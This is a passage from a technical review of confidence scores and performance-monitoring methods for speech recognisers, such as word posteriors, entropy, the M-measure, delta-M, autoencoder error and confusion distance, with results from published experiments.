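| Rival | – | a 0.08 | heat 0.22 | in 0.22 | town 0.31 |

The fourth position assigns a probability to the absence of a word. Unlike ordinary word scores, a confusion network can therefore show a possible deletion, but only if at least one path in the lattice contains the missing word.

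Choosing the best candidate in each place can also improve the transcript. In one of Mangu and colleagues' examples, a speaker said "I'm doing fine" and the highest-scoring path was "I do inside", with a posterior of only 0.16. Choosing by place gave "by doing fine", which has one error instead of three. On a Switchboard test set, this method lowered the WER from 38.5% to 37.3%.

Wessel, Macherey and Ney (1999), in *A comparison of word graph and n-best list based confidence measures*, tested posteriors on three collections, including English business news and German dialogues. Posteriors from lattices, which they call word graphs, worked better than those from N-best lists. Both clearly outperformed two older cues, the number of competing words at a given moment and the stability of a word when the search settings change.

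Posteriors can be informative even when a recogniser makes many errors. About a quarter of the places in Mangu and colleagues' Switchboard networks had only one candidate, and it was right 97% of the time. Another quarter had two candidates, and the better one was right 90% of the time. These results do not show that posteriors stay informative under mismatch, because the recogniser was trained on about 60 hours of Switchboard conversations.

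Mangu and colleagues note that posteriors also tend to be too high because the sum covers only some of the possible word sequences. The HMM also treats neighbouring frames as independent evidence, which exaggerates the differences between paths. To counter this, the team divided the acoustic log-likelihoods by 12, a factor they tuned on separate Switchboard data. Without this scaling, the gaps in the heating example would be twelve times as wide, and the best path would have a posterior of 0.99999.

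### What normalisation hides

Path posteriors lose the overall level of the path scores, just as softmax posteriors lose the level of the activations. If sᵢ is the log score of path i and strange audio lowers every path's score by the same amount c, the new posterior is

exp(sᵢ − c) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ − c) = exp(−c) exp(sᵢ) / [exp(−c) Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)] = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The factor exp(−c) cancels, so if the four scores in the heating example were −600, −601, −602 and −602, "heating" would still have a posterior of 0.78, although all four transcripts would fit the audio very poorly. A longer list of candidates would not help, since the cancellation also occurs when the sum covers every possible sequence. Likelihood ratios have the same weakness if the word model's and the filler's log scores fall by the same amount. P(X) falls when audio is unlike the training data, and dividing by it removes that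 information.

Real noise lowers some scores more than others. It often blurs the differences between words, so more candidates survive the search and each gets a smaller posterior. But a posterior can still be high in noise, because small advantages add up over time. If two candidates both fit 100 frames badly but one scores 0.05 log units better per frame, it finishes 5 log units ahead and gets a posterior of 0.993. When the audio favours no candidate, the language model determines the result, and a common phrase can win by a wide margin.

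Measures of absolute fit avoid the cancellation. Pinto and Sitaram (2005), in *Confidence measures in speech recognition based on probability distribution of likelihoods*, compare each frame's likelihood with the usual values for its HMM state. If a state's frames normally have log-likelihoods around −60, and nearly all lie between −70 and −50, a frame at −75 is suspicious even if every other state fits it worse. A phone's score is the geometric mean of its frame scores, and a separate score falls when the phone is much longer or shorter than expected.

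A measure of absolute fit would detect a drop of 500 in every score. But unusual audio does not always cause recognition errors. A different microphone may lower all likelihoods without changing which word scores highest, and the measure would then assign low confidence to a correct transcript.

### Combining many cues

Since each score misses some errors, many researchers trained a classifier to combine several scores. Weintraub and colleagues gave a neural network 13 cues about each word: five likelihood ratios, four cues from the language model, three posteriors from the N-best list, and the number of phones, because short words tend to be misrecognised more often. The network had two hidden layers of 50 units. They trained it on about 20,500 Switchboard words marked right or wrong and tested it on about 2,400 others.

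| Cues | Words misjudged |
|---|---|
| None (call every word right) | 48.9% |
| Language model's trigram probability | 46.2% |
| Best likelihood ratio | 34.7% |
| Best N-best posterior | 31.4% |
| All 13 | 27.7% |
| All except the best N-best posterior | 29.6% |

Most of the gain comes from the N-best posterior, which uses both the acoustic and the language model. Removing any other single cue left the error between 27.8% and 28.2%, and with 2,400 test words such small differences may be due to chance. The training and test words came from the same collection, so the experiment does not show whether the learnt combination would work on other speech.

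Huang and Jiang (1998), in *An Experimental Study on Confidence Measures for Robust Speech Recognition*, reached a similar result at Microsoft with a simpler classifier. A linear combination of several features accepted 80% fewer wrong words than their one-feature baseline. In a separate experiment, they tried to detect mispronounced words as new users read sample text to the system. Scores built from parts of words, with weights trained to separate good from bad pronunciations, reduced the equal error rate by 15%.

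Jiang's survey, *Confidence measures for speech recognition* (2005), sorts the methods into three families: combinations of predictor features, posterior probabilities and utterance verification. The families overlap a good deal, because a filler model and a lattice are both ways to estimate P(X), and posteriors are often the strongest input to a combined classifier. Combining features can reduce errors even though the usual ones are not statistically independent. Weintraub and colleagues' cues overlapped heavily, yet combining them lowered the error from 31.4% to 27.7%. Ajorloo's lecture slides, *Speech Recognition Results Confidence Measures*, which use the same three families, are therefore too strict in stating that a combination can improve on its parts only if they are independent.

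### Business news and broadcast news

Williams and Renals chose to keep the causes of low confidence apart instead of merging them in a classifier. Their recogniser, ABBOT, was a hybrid in which a neural network computed the posterior of every phone for every frame. The network's output already has P(X) divided out, so they needed no filler model. Their main score for a phone that lasts D frames is the average log posterior along the recogniser's alignment:

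nPP = (1/D) Σ log P(phone | audio up to frame n)

A word's score is the average of its phone scores. It uses neither the language model nor competing words, so a word can score badly even if the lattice contains no alternative to it. The score is still normalised, because the posteriors of all phones add up to one in each frame.

Two words from their business-news recordings show the promise and limits of the score. One speaker said "Bedouin", which was not in the recogniser's vocabulary, and the recogniser output "better one". The two differ by one phone in ABBOT's dictionary. The wrong vowel scored −5.67, against −0.41 for the right one, but the average over the whole output was −1.35. Another speaker said "funds" without pronouncing the d, and the recogniser output the correct word. Because the dictionary pronunciation included the d, "funds" scored −1.53, lower than the incorrect "better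 one". Removing the d from the dictionary entry raised the score to −0.16.

For the main comparison, Williams and Renals (1999), in *Confidence Measures from Local Posterior Probability Estimates*, used 310 business-news sentences that people had read aloud in a quiet office, and about three hours of radio and television news with telephone interviews, music and background noise. They compared their phone scores with lattice density, the average number of competing words per frame, which depends on both the acoustic and the language model. The areas under the ROC curve for words were:

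| Score | Language model involved | Business news | Broadcast news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice density | yes | 0.777 | 0.770 |
| Phone posterior (nPP) | no | 0.694 | 0.750 |
| Entropy of the phone posteriors | no | 0.610 | 0.664 |

Lattice density had a clear lead on business news and a small one on broadcast news. A second metric was the total number of wrong decisions, meaning wrong words accepted plus right words rejected. By this metric, the phone posterior was the best score on broadcast news, where rejecting the lowest-scoring 10.2% of words reduced wrong decisions by 11.6%. On business news, where about 15% of the words were wrong, no score was good enough to make any rejection worthwhile. The two metrics probably disagree because, at a low rejection rate, the second depends only on whether the very worst words rank at the bottom.

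Williams and Renals attribute lattice density's smaller lead on broadcast news to the language model. A model that predicts each word from the two before it captures the regular grammar of newspaper sentences quite well. Much of broadcast news is spontaneous, so such a model fits it less closely and its predictions are a weaker guide to which words are right. A phone recognition test in the same study supports this explanation. When the recogniser used only a simple model of phone order, the ROC area of lattice density on business news fell to 0.52, close to guessing, while the phone posterior reached 0.84.

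They explain the phone posterior's behaviour by poor dictionary entries, which lower the scores of many correct words, such as "funds", and so hide the small drop that an unknown word causes. Music and other non-speech sounds cause a much larger drop, which remains visible, so a gross acoustic mismatch can be easier to detect than a subtle error in clean speech. In *Confidence Measures Derived from an Acceptor HMM*, they tested this explanation by reducing the vocabulary from 60,000 to 5,000 words, which raised the share of unknown words from 0.58% to 8.56%. The recogniser then had to replace unknown words with words that sounded less like them, and rejection became beneficial even on clean business news.

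However, the data in these tests were not wholly unlike the recogniser's training data. ABBOT had been trained on about 39 hours of broadcast news before the 1999 test, and its language model on 132 million words of broadcast text.

### Noisy and non-native speech

The 1998 study also divided broadcast news into seven acoustic conditions. On clean, planned speech, the scores behaved much as they had on business news. In the noisiest condition, the language model's score was completely uninformative, while the entropy of the phone posteriors, a weak measure on clean speech, did well. The threshold that worked best across all conditions rejected too many words in the clean speech and too few in the noisiest.

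Recordings that contain only noise were harder still. Huang and Jiang called noise the most challenging kind of recognition error to detect. They added explicit noise models and a second classifier, which reduced the rejection error from about 22% for their baseline to 7%. Because the noise models need examples of noise, the result mostly applies to kinds of noise that the developers have foreseen.

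Some systems aimed to reject whole sentences from outside the expected domain. Rivlin, Cohen and colleagues (1996), in *A Phone-Dependent Confidence Measure for Utterance Rejection*, averaged phone posteriors over the utterance so that one threshold could work for any word sequence. The broadcast-news results cast some doubt on using a single threshold when the acoustics change as well as the words.

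The evidence on non-native speech from this period is mostly about recognition, with little on confidence. Mangu and colleagues' broadcast-news recogniser had a WER of 13.0% on clean read speech, 52.3% on non-native speakers and 53.9% on a mix of the remaining, often difficult, conditions. Choosing words by their posteriors in a confusion network lowered these to 11.9%, 51.8% and 52.7%. On telephone speech the WER stayed at 42.1%. The small gain for non-native speakers suggests that word posteriors still contained some information there, but choosing a slightly better word from a lattice is a much easier test than detecting that half the transcript is wrong.

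## Predicting failure from a neural network's outputs, 2003 to 2022

A hybrid recogniser can score a word only after its search has finished. By then, it has built a whole transcript on the neural network's posteriors, even if they were wrong from the start. A group around Hynek Hermansky, first at the IDIAP institute in Switzerland and later at Johns Hopkins University, therefore studied how to tell whether a network is working on a given stretch of audio, a task they called performance monitoring. Most monitors estimate this directly from the posteriors, before any search for words. The estimate covers a few seconds of speech instead of a single word.

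Hermansky, Mesgarani and Thomas, in *Performance Monitoring for Robustness in Automatic Recognition of Speech*, start from the premise that a network performs best on the data it learnt from, and that any departure from those data can only make it worse. Software can compare the network's usual outputs on training speech with its outputs on new audio, without knowing which outputs are right. Their example is a matrix with a row and a column for every phone. Each cell holds the average product of two phones' posteriors, each first compressed by taking its fifth root. Clean and distorted speech produce different matrices, and the correlation between the two serves as the score.

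In *Estimating Classifier Performance in Unknown Noise*, Variani and Hermansky (2012) used a similar comparison. Their score adds the distance between the average log posteriors in training and test speech to the log ratio of the determinants of the two matrices. They tested it on clean speech and on 28 noisy versions of the same recordings, made with four noises at seven levels. The correlation between the score and the recognition error rose with the length of the excerpt and levelled off at about four seconds, so a monitor of this kind can assess whole sentences but is poorly suited to single words.

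### Unusual audio and audio that defeats the network

Hermansky and colleagues, in the report on the 2014 workshop about predicting a network's accuracy, explain why it is not enough to distrust every recording that differs from the training data. Audio can lie well within the range of the training data even when something has corrupted the information it carries. Two people talking at once could be an example, since every sound in the mixture may be familiar and the words still impossible to separate. Conversely, a new microphone can change the sound without causing errors. A detector that examines only the audio would also have to produce the same result for every network, whatever speech each was trained on.

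Comparing a network's outputs instead of its input sounds partly avoids flagging differences that don't affect recognition. If the network has learnt to ignore differences between microphones, those differences will have mostly disappeared by the last layer, and anything still unusual there is more likely to matter. However, the method still only looks for anomalies, and it can detect a failure only if the failure changes the outputs in a way the chosen statistic measures.

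### Entropy as a monitor

Entropy is the simplest such statistic because it requires no record of the training data. Misra, Bourlard and Tyagi (2003), in *New Entropy Based Combination Rules in HMM/ANN Multi-Stream ASR*, trained small networks on clean telephone recordings of spoken numbers, with a vocabulary of 30 words and 27 phones, and then added noise to the test calls. For their standard network, the WER and the entropy, averaged over all frames, were:

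| Test audio | WER | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10.2% | 0.74 |
| Car noise, 0 dB | 13.3% | 0.94 |
| Factory noise, 18 dB | 12.7% | 0.90 |
| Factory noise, 12 dB | 18.9% | 1.09 |
| Factory noise, 6 dB | 33.1% | 1.33 |
| Factory noise, 0 dB | 56.2% | 1.42 |

Entropy tracks the word error rate (WER) quite well across the two noises. Strong car noise and weak factory noise cause about the same number of errors and give similar entropies. But entropy rises more slowly when errors are frequent, which is when a monitor is most needed. As the signal-to-noise ratio in factory noise falls from 12 to 6 dB, the WER rises by 14 points and the entropy by 0.24. From 6 to 0 dB, the WER rises by another 23 points but the entropy by only 0.09.

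The team wanted entropy for combining networks. They trained seven, one for each combination of three kinds of acoustic measurement, and averaged their posteriors in every frame with weights inversely proportional to the entropy h:

wᵢ = (1/hᵢ) / Σₖ (1/hₖ)

Two networks with entropies of 0.5 and 1.5 would get weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The best variant gave almost no weight to networks whose entropy was above the average for that frame, and it made 10.5% fewer word errors than the standard network, averaged over both noises. Choosing among networks achieves little when all of them are failing, and in factory noise at 0 dB this variant only reduced the word error rate from 56.2% to 54.7%.

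Another variant used only the network with the lowest entropy in each frame. In factory noise at 0 dB, the chosen outputs had an average entropy of 0.96, nearly the same as the standard network's in car noise at 0 dB, but their WER was 55.7%, compared with 13.3% for the standard network. The lowest of seven entropies will be low on almost any audio, so the entropy of outputs chosen this way is not comparable with that of a single network and is a poor guide to how many errors remain.

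### The M-measure

Entropy treats each frame separately, so it ignores how the posteriors change over time. A phone lasts only a few frames, so posteriors a fifth of a second apart should usually favour different phones. Noise and echoes smear the posteriors over time and make distant frames look alike. *Mean temporal distance* (Hermansky, Variani and Peddinti, 2013) turned this effect into a score that later papers call the M-measure.

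The calculation takes the posterior vectors of two frames, p and q, which are Δt frames apart, and measures how much they differ. The usual measure is the symmetric Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing probability distributions:

D(p, q) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ) + Σₖ qₖ log(qₖ/pₖ)

It is zero when the two vectors are identical and grows as they favour different phones. The M-measure for the gap Δt is the average divergence over all pairs of frames with that gap in a recording of T frames:

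M(Δt) = 1/(T − Δt) · Σₜ D(pₜ₋Δₜ, pₜ)

M is small for very short gaps, even on perfect speech, because both frames usually belong to the same phone. It rises with the gap and levels off at about 200 milliseconds, which the 2013 paper takes as the distance over which neighbouring speech sounds influence each other. Most later users average M over a range of gaps, such as 100 to 800 milliseconds.

An invented case with three phones shows how the M-measure and entropy can part ways. The posteriors are for two frames 200 milliseconds apart, and the speaker has moved from the first phone to the second:

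| Audio | First frame | Second frame | Entropy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear speech | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.39 | 4.91 |
| Noise at all frequencies | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.30, 0.50, 0.20 | 1.03 | 0.20 |
| Steady hum | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.39 | 0 |

Noise that covers all frequencies flattens the posteriors, so entropy rises and the divergence between frames falls. Both changes indicate a problem. A steady hum may instead resemble one phone, and the network then outputs that phone with a posterior of 0.90 in every frame. The entropy is the same as on clear speech, but the divergence is zero because the output stays constant. That indicates a problem because no speaker holds one sound without change.

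Hermansky, Mallidi and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting error rates for unknown data in automatic speech recognition*, used the M-measure to predict the WER under ten noises missing from the training data, over a wide range of levels. Its predictions and those of a second method were about twice as accurate as predictions from entropy. The second method learns the typical rise and fall of each phone's posterior from clean speech and counts how often the same pattern occurs in the test audio. When the team left out noises that contained speech, the prediction error was 3.1%, against 15.0% for entropy.

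Leaving out those noises matters because background voices are among the most common kinds of interference. A background voice moves from phone to phone at the same pace as the voice at the microphone. If the network's outputs follow the wrong speaker, or switch between the two, they still change as speech does, so there is no reason to expect a measure of change over time to fall.

Castro Martinez, Spille and colleagues (2022), in *Prediction of speech intelligibility with DNN-based performance measures*, found signs of the same problem. They needed WER estimates in order to predict how well people with normal hearing understand sentences in noise. The M-measure is not itself an error rate, so they fitted a curve to transcribed speech from a separate speaker:

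WER = 290% · exp(−0.213 M), with a ceiling of 100%

An M of 5 or less corresponds to complete failure, an M of 10 to a word error rate of about 34%, and an M of 20 to about 4%. Estimated and actual error rates had a correlation of 0.98, with a typical error of 7.7 percentage points, but the estimates were too low when the interfering sound was one person talking.

The high correlation comes from favourable conditions. Every sentence had five words from a vocabulary of 50, and the network had trained on different excerpts of the same noises used in the test. The curve also depends on the network, so anyone who changes the recogniser must refit the curve on transcribed speech. Without such a fit, the M-measure can rank recordings but cannot give their error rates.

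Meyer, Mallidi and colleagues (2016), in *Performance monitoring for automatic speech recognition in noisy multi-channel environments*, simulated the signals of hearing aids worn behind the ear and varied the noise, the reverberation and the directional filtering. Entropy predicted the word error rate only moderately well, except with added noise. The M-measure and the phone-pattern method correlated very strongly with the word error rate in all conditions.

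### Delta-M

The M-measure has its own weakness. Two frames half a second apart may belong to the same phone, since common vowels recur often, and a good network should then give them similar posteriors, but this similarity lowers the M-measure. Any large change in the posteriors also raises it, whether or not the phone has changed.

Delta-M corrects for both. From training transcripts, software first counts what share of frame pairs with a given gap belong to the same phone, s(Δt), and what share do not, 1 − s(Δt). The measured M-value for each gap is then roughly a mixture:

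M(Δt) ≈ s(Δt) · M_same + (1 − s(Δt)) · M_different

M_same is the average divergence between frames of the same phone, and M_different the average between frames of different phones. Neither is directly observable on a new recording, because nobody knows which phones were spoken. But the equation holds for every gap with the same two unknowns. Ogawa, Mallidi and colleagues, in *A new efficient measure for accuracy prediction*, write it down for 20 gaps from 10 to 800 milliseconds and find the two values that fit all the equations best. The score is the difference:

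delta-M = M_different − M_same

As an example with two gaps, suppose that frames 10 milliseconds apart share a phone 85% of the time, and frames 400 milliseconds apart 6% of the time. A network that separates phones well might have M-values of 1.10 and 4.26 at these gaps. Solving the two equations gives M_same = 0.5, M_different = 4.5 and a delta-M of 4.0. Suppose that another network's output flickers at random between phones. Its M-value might be 3.0 at both gaps, which looks reasonable, but solving the equations gives M_same = M_different = 3.0 and a delta-M of zero. This network's outputs differ as much over 10 milliseconds as over 400, whereas speech usually changes less over the shorter gap.

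### The 2014 workshop

Researchers from eight institutions, Hermansky and Ogawa among them, studied delta-M and competing measures at the 2014 Frederick Jelinek Memorial Workshop in Prague. They used TIMIT, a collection of short English sentences read aloud, with hand-made phone labels. They split the frequency range into five bands and trained a network on each. Further networks merged the outputs for each of the 31 possible combinations of bands, from a single band to all five. Researchers call each combination a stream and the design multistream recognition. The idea is that noise confined to a few frequencies spoils some streams and leaves others intact, so a system that can identify the intact ones could keep working.

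The main test used networks trained on clean speech. Each of the 400 test sentences came in ten versions, one clean and nine noisy. Seven of the noises covered all frequencies, including babble and subway noise at 15 dB and street and car noise at 5 dB. The other two were exhibition-hall noise at 0 dB, confined to the second or the fourth band. The 31 streams and ten versions gave 310 sets of posteriors. The monitors scored all 31 streams for each sentence using only that sentence.

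The first test measured how well these scores correlated with the share of phones that each stream recognised correctly. Hermansky and colleagues report that delta-M had the highest correlations in all conditions. In the longer account, however, Ogawa and colleagues report that delta-M clearly outperformed entropy and the M-measure when noise affected a single band, but was about equal to the M-measure and no better than entropy when noise covered all frequencies.

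A correlation across 31 streams on one sentence shows whether a monitor can identify which of several networks is doing best on that sentence. Some streams had only one frequency band and others had all five, so their accuracy must have differed a good deal even on clean speech, and part of the correlation may come from that. The test does not show whether a monitor could detect that a recogniser had done well on one sentence and failed completely on the next, which is what the user of a single recogniser needs to know.

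In the second test, the system used only the best-scoring stream for each sentence, and the researchers measured the phone error rate, which applies the WER formula to speech sounds. Every monitor did better than using all five bands. Delta-M did best, with a small but consistent lead in noise across all frequencies and a larger one in single-band noise. A perfect choice of stream would have produced even fewer errors. The older method of averaging the likelihood along the recogniser's best path, which needs a full search, did about as well as entropy.

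The lead in single-band noise has the same cause as in the steady hum example. Hermansky and colleagues explain that narrow-band noise can make a network give high probabilities to entirely wrong outputs, which results in low entropy. This is especially harmful for stream selection, because a stream that includes the noisy band may have lower entropy than a clean one, and a system that picks the lowest entropy then selects the corrupted stream. Delta-M gives the corrupted stream a lower score because the noise does not change the way speech does.

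Ogawa and colleagues added up the phone posteriors within seven broad classes, such as vowels, nasals and plosives (sounds like "p" and "t"), and calculated the scores from these totals. This improved all three monitors in single-band noise but none in noise across all frequencies.

A further experiment changed what the networks had in common. Each of ten networks trained on speech in one condition, either clean or with one of nine noises, and an eleventh trained on all ten conditions together. The test speech contained the same nine noises at levels from 0 to 20 dB. The average phone error rates were:

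| Choice of network | Phone error rate |
|---|---|
| Network trained on clean speech | 54.0% |
| Network trained on all conditions | 33.3% |
| Lowest entropy | 34.4% |
| Highest M-measure | 33.2% |
| Highest delta-M | 32.6% |
| Two highest delta-M scores, combined | 31.6% |
| Network trained on the same noise | 31.6% |
| Best network for each sentence, chosen with the answers | 27.7% |

Choosing a network by entropy was worse than always using the network trained on everything. Choosing by delta-M was slightly better than that network, removing 0.7 points of error, but a perfect choice would have removed 5.6. Combining the two networks delta-M ranked highest did as well as knowing which noise was present. At least one network had been trained on each noise, so this was not a test of unknown conditions. With all types of noise in the training mix, most of the benefit came from the training,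 and the monitor could add little more.

When the workshop ended, it was still unclear how much speech a monitor needs. Most results were based on one sentence at a time, but preliminary evidence suggested that predictions kept improving with more speech, up to tens of sentences. Using that much speech would suit a long recording with constant background noise better than a brief command to a voice assistant.

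### Autoencoder reconstruction error

Entropy and the M-measure both assume something about what good outputs look like. An autoencoder learns it from examples. It is a network trained to reproduce its own input, with a layer in the middle that is too narrow to pass everything through. In Mallidi, Ogawa and colleagues, in *Autoencoder based multi-stream combination for noise robust speech recognition*, this layer had 24 units between two layers of 512. The autoencoder's input x was the output of the recogniser's network on training speech, and training minimised the squared difference between x and the reproduction x̂:

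‖e‖² = ‖x − x̂‖²

The autoencoder compresses its input to 24 numbers, so it can reproduce patterns that are common in its training data but reproduces others badly. A large error on new audio therefore means that the recogniser's network is producing outputs unlike those it produced in training.

The team tested whether reconstruction error tracks word error rate (WER) on Aurora-4, which contains newspaper sentences in 14 versions, with six noises and several microphones. The recogniser had been trained only on the clean recordings. Average reconstruction error and WER had a correlation of 0.82 across the 112 combinations of speaker and version. The WER of their recognisers ranged from about 3% on clean speech to well over 50% with both noise and a different microphone. Such a wide range of conditions probably inflates the correlation.

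The correlation was 0.61 when the input was the logarithms of phone posteriors, and 0.80 or 0.82 when it was activations, which the team simplified by standard statistical transformations. Mallidi and colleagues suggest that the posteriors lose detail about individual HMM states because they merge all states of a phone. The posteriors also lack the activations' overall level, which softmax removes, so it is unclear from this experiment which loss matters more.

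As in the work on entropy, the purpose was to combine networks. One network used short-term measurements of the spectrum, and the other used slower changes in energy over about a second. In each frame, the system weighted their posteriors by the inverse of the squared reconstruction error. The WERs were:

| Test audio | Short-term network | Slow-change network | Weighted by entropy | Weighted by autoencoder |
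|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.4% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| Added noise | 55.4% | 41.6% | 37.5% | 36.0% |
| Different microphone | 42.5% | 17.2% | 18.9% | 15.2% |
| Both | 71.8% | 59.0% | 56.8% | 54.4% |

With a different microphone, weighting the networks by entropy gave a worse result than using the better network alone. The short-term network made two and a half times as many errors as the other network, but its entropy evidently did not rise enough for the system to discount it. Using weights from the autoencoder avoided this problem.

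Mallidi and colleagues also tried the method on real telephone and microphone recordings in Tok Pisin, a language of Papua New Guinea. In most conditions the autoencoder's weights gave a WER about one percentage point lower than the better network's, but in calls from the street they raised it from 43.8% to 44.2%. On recordings from a distant microphone the WER fell from 70.0% to 68.7%, still too high for the transcripts to be of much use.

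The M-measure averages over a stretch of speech, but reconstruction error is available for every frame, so weights based on it can change as noise comes and goes. *Stream Attention for Far-Field Multi-Microphone ASR* (Wang, Yan and Hermansky, 2017) applies the same principle to several microphones in one room, weighting each by the performance predicted from its posteriors.

### Posteriors with and without language constraints

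Besides low-quality sound, a recogniser may fail because the speaker uses a word outside its vocabulary. The network's posteriors may then be excellent while the transcript is wrong. Ketabdar and Hermansky (2006), in *Identifying unexpected words using in-context and out-of-context phoneme posteriors*, looked for this mismatch by computing the phone posteriors twice.

The first set comes straight from the network and depends only on a short span of audio. For the second, an HMM takes these posteriors and combines them with the vocabulary, the grammar and the rest of the utterance. It raises the posteriors of phones that fit a permitted word and lowers the others. In each frame, the program then measures how far the constrained posteriors C have moved from the unconstrained ones S:

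KL = Σᵢ Sᵢ log₂(Sᵢ/Cᵢ)

It smooths the values over ten frames and flags an unexpected word where the smoothed value exceeds a threshold. Unlike older posterior scores, such as those of Williams and Renals, this method does not require locating the start of a word or phone.

Ketabdar and Hermansky tested the method on recordings of spoken digits, removing one digit at a time from the vocabulary. When someone said "five three zero" and the recogniser had no word "three", the divergence rose sharply in the middle of the utterance. Over about 2,200 test utterances, the method had a larger area under the ROC curve than two conventional scores that averaged log posteriors over the phones of each word. But the vocabulary had about ten words, so a missing digit had few similar-sounding substitutes. In a vocabulary of tens of thousands, a missing word often sounds like other entries, as "Bedouin"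 sounded like "better one", and the two sets of posteriors would then differ much less.

A large divergence is also ambiguous. The divergence is 2.1 bits in a frame where the network clearly prefers one phone (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and the constraints force another (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). It is 1.3 bits when noise has left the network undecided (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) and the constraints settle on the first phone (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), even though the transcript may be correct. Ketabdar and Hermansky acknowledge that a large difference can also mean that the constrained posteriors are correct and the network was wrong. This ambiguity could be frequent under gross mismatch, because that is when the network's outputs need the most correction from the vocabulary and grammar.

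### The confusion distance

The measures above served mainly to choose or combine networks. Mitra and Franco, then at the research institute SRI International, instead wanted to use theirs to keep bad transcripts out of the data for retraining their recogniser.

In *Leveraging Deep Neural Network Activation Entropy to Cope with Unseen Data*, Mitra and Franco (2017) first tried using activations inside the network. They calculated the entropy of each hidden-layer unit's values over windows of about a second, then combined the results for all units into one number per recording. Its correlation with WER on unfamiliar noisy speech was about 0.4, which would leave most of the variation in WER unexplained.

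In 2018 Mitra and Franco turned to the activations of the output layer. Their confusion distance (CD) sorts the activations of a frame from highest to lowest, y₁ ≥ y₂ ≥ y₃ and so on. It subtracts the average of the next β activations from the average of the top α:

CD = (y₁ + … + y_α)/α − (y_{α+1} + … + y_{α+β})/β

The best setting was α = 1 and β = 2, which compares the winner with the average of the two runners-up:

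CD = y₁ − (y₂ + y₃)/2

This gives 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 for the clear frame with activations 5, 2 and 1, and 2.5 − 1.75 = 0.75 for the muddled frame with activations 2.5, 2 and 1.5.

Although the formula uses activations, posteriors contain the same information. Since ln pᵢ is xᵢ minus a term that is equal for all classes, the term disappears when one subtracts two log posteriors:

ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = xᵢ − xⱼ

The best confusion distance is the average of two log-ratios, ln(p₁/p₂) and ln(p₁/p₃). A value of 3.5 means that the winning class's posterior is about 33 times the geometric mean of its two closest rivals' posteriors, and 0.75 means about twice. The confusion distance, like softmax, therefore discards the overall level of the activations.

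On clear speech, the winning state's posterior is often so close to 1 that it hardly varies, while the confusion distance, which uses log-ratios, keeps growing as the winner's lead widens. But the confusion distance ignores every class below the top three. Suppose a network with 3,125 states gives one state an activation of 5, two others 2 and 1, and the rest 0. The confusion distance is 3.5 (5 minus the mean of 2 and 1), as it can be on clear speech, but the winner's posterior is only 0.045 because the 3,122 states at 0 share nearly all the probability. Entropy would be high in this frame, so it would show uncertainty that the confusion distance misses.

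Mitra and Franco average the values over all frames of an utterance. If 300 frames score 3.5, like the clear one, and 100 score 0.75, like the muddled one, the average is (300 × 3.5 + 100 × 0.75)/400 = 2.81. With equal numbers of each, it is 2.13.

These values mean little by themselves, so the threshold θ comes from the training data. The program calculates the average confusion distance for each training utterance and finds the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of these numbers. It accepts a new utterance if its value is above

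θ = μ − 2σ

If the training utterances had a mean of 3.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the threshold would be 2.6. The program would keep the utterance with 2.81 and drop the one with 2.13. The rule needs no transcripts of the new audio, and it rejects only utterances whose scores would be rare in the training set.

### Testing the confusion distance by retraining

The recogniser had been trained on the Aurora-4 training set, about 15 hours of noisy newspaper sentences with no reverberant speech. Mitra and Franco ran it on a second set of read sentences to which other researchers had added simulated room echoes and background noise. They then continued its training on the original data and the new audio, using the recogniser's own output as transcripts for the new audio. The tests used other sentences with simulated echoes and some that people had read in a real, noisy room.

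They chose the settings on a transcribed development set, starting with α and β. To compare values, they ranked the new recordings by confusion distance and adapted the recogniser on the top 4,000. Adapting on all the recordings gave a WER of 24.4% on simulated and 33.7% on real reverberant speech. Selection with α = 1 and β = 2 reduced these to 22.3% and 31.5%. Two other settings were clearly worse than no selection. Setting α = β = 1, which makes the distance equal to the gap between the two highest activations, gave 28.4% and 35.1%. Setting α = β = 3 gave 28.5% and 36.5%.

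The simplest version of the idea did surprisingly badly. One likely reason is that the classes are HMM states, each a portion of a speech sound in a particular context. The two highest activations often belong to neighbouring portions of the same sound or to the same sound in two contexts, in which case a small gap between them is harmless. Adding a third class makes the comparison more likely to include a different sound, though Mitra and Franco do not test this explanation.

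With α = 1 and β = 2, they tried five thresholds on the same development set:

| Recordings used for adaptation | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| All | 24.4% | 33.7% |
| Above μ | 25.3% | 34.0% |
| Above μ − σ | 23.1% | 32.6% |
| Above μ − 2σ | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| Above μ − 3σ | 23.3% | 32.4% |
| Above μ − 4σ | 23.6% | 33.8% |

A threshold at the training mean was worse than no selection, probably because it excluded too many usable recordings. Utterances with a low confusion distance differ most from the original training data, and the recogniser can learn the most from them if their transcripts are good enough. The loosest threshold was slightly worse than no selection on the real recordings.

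On the separate test set, with the settings fixed, the WERs were:

| Recogniser | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Not adapted | 37.8% | 46.9% |
| Adapted on all recordings | 22.7% | 37.4% |
| Adapted on selected recordings | 21.1% | 35.0% |
| Trained on transcribed reverberant speech | 10.0% | 21.2% |

The last row comes from the 2017 study by Mitra and Franco, which used the same starting recogniser and test set. On the real recordings, adaptation without selection lowered the WER by 9.5 points, and selection lowered it by another 2.4. Selection removed 6% of the remaining errors on real speech and 7% on simulated speech. Correct transcripts would have helped far more. Repeating the process also had a larger effect than selection. In the 2017 study, with recordings selected by hidden-layer entropy, the WER fell from 36.4% after the first round of transcribing and retraining to 31.0% after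 the fourth.

The experiment supports the confusion distance only indirectly. Mitra and Franco show that the average distance is lower on reverberant speech than on the training data, but they report no correlation with WER, no ROC curve and no count of how many failed utterances the threshold caught. The WER after retraining also depends on how much data remains and how varied it is. The paper does not compare the measure with entropy, the highest posterior or a random selection of the same size, so it is unclear whether it is better than simpler scores. Mitra and Franco also used transcripts of reverberant speech to choose settings, and such transcripts would not be available for truly unfamiliar audio.

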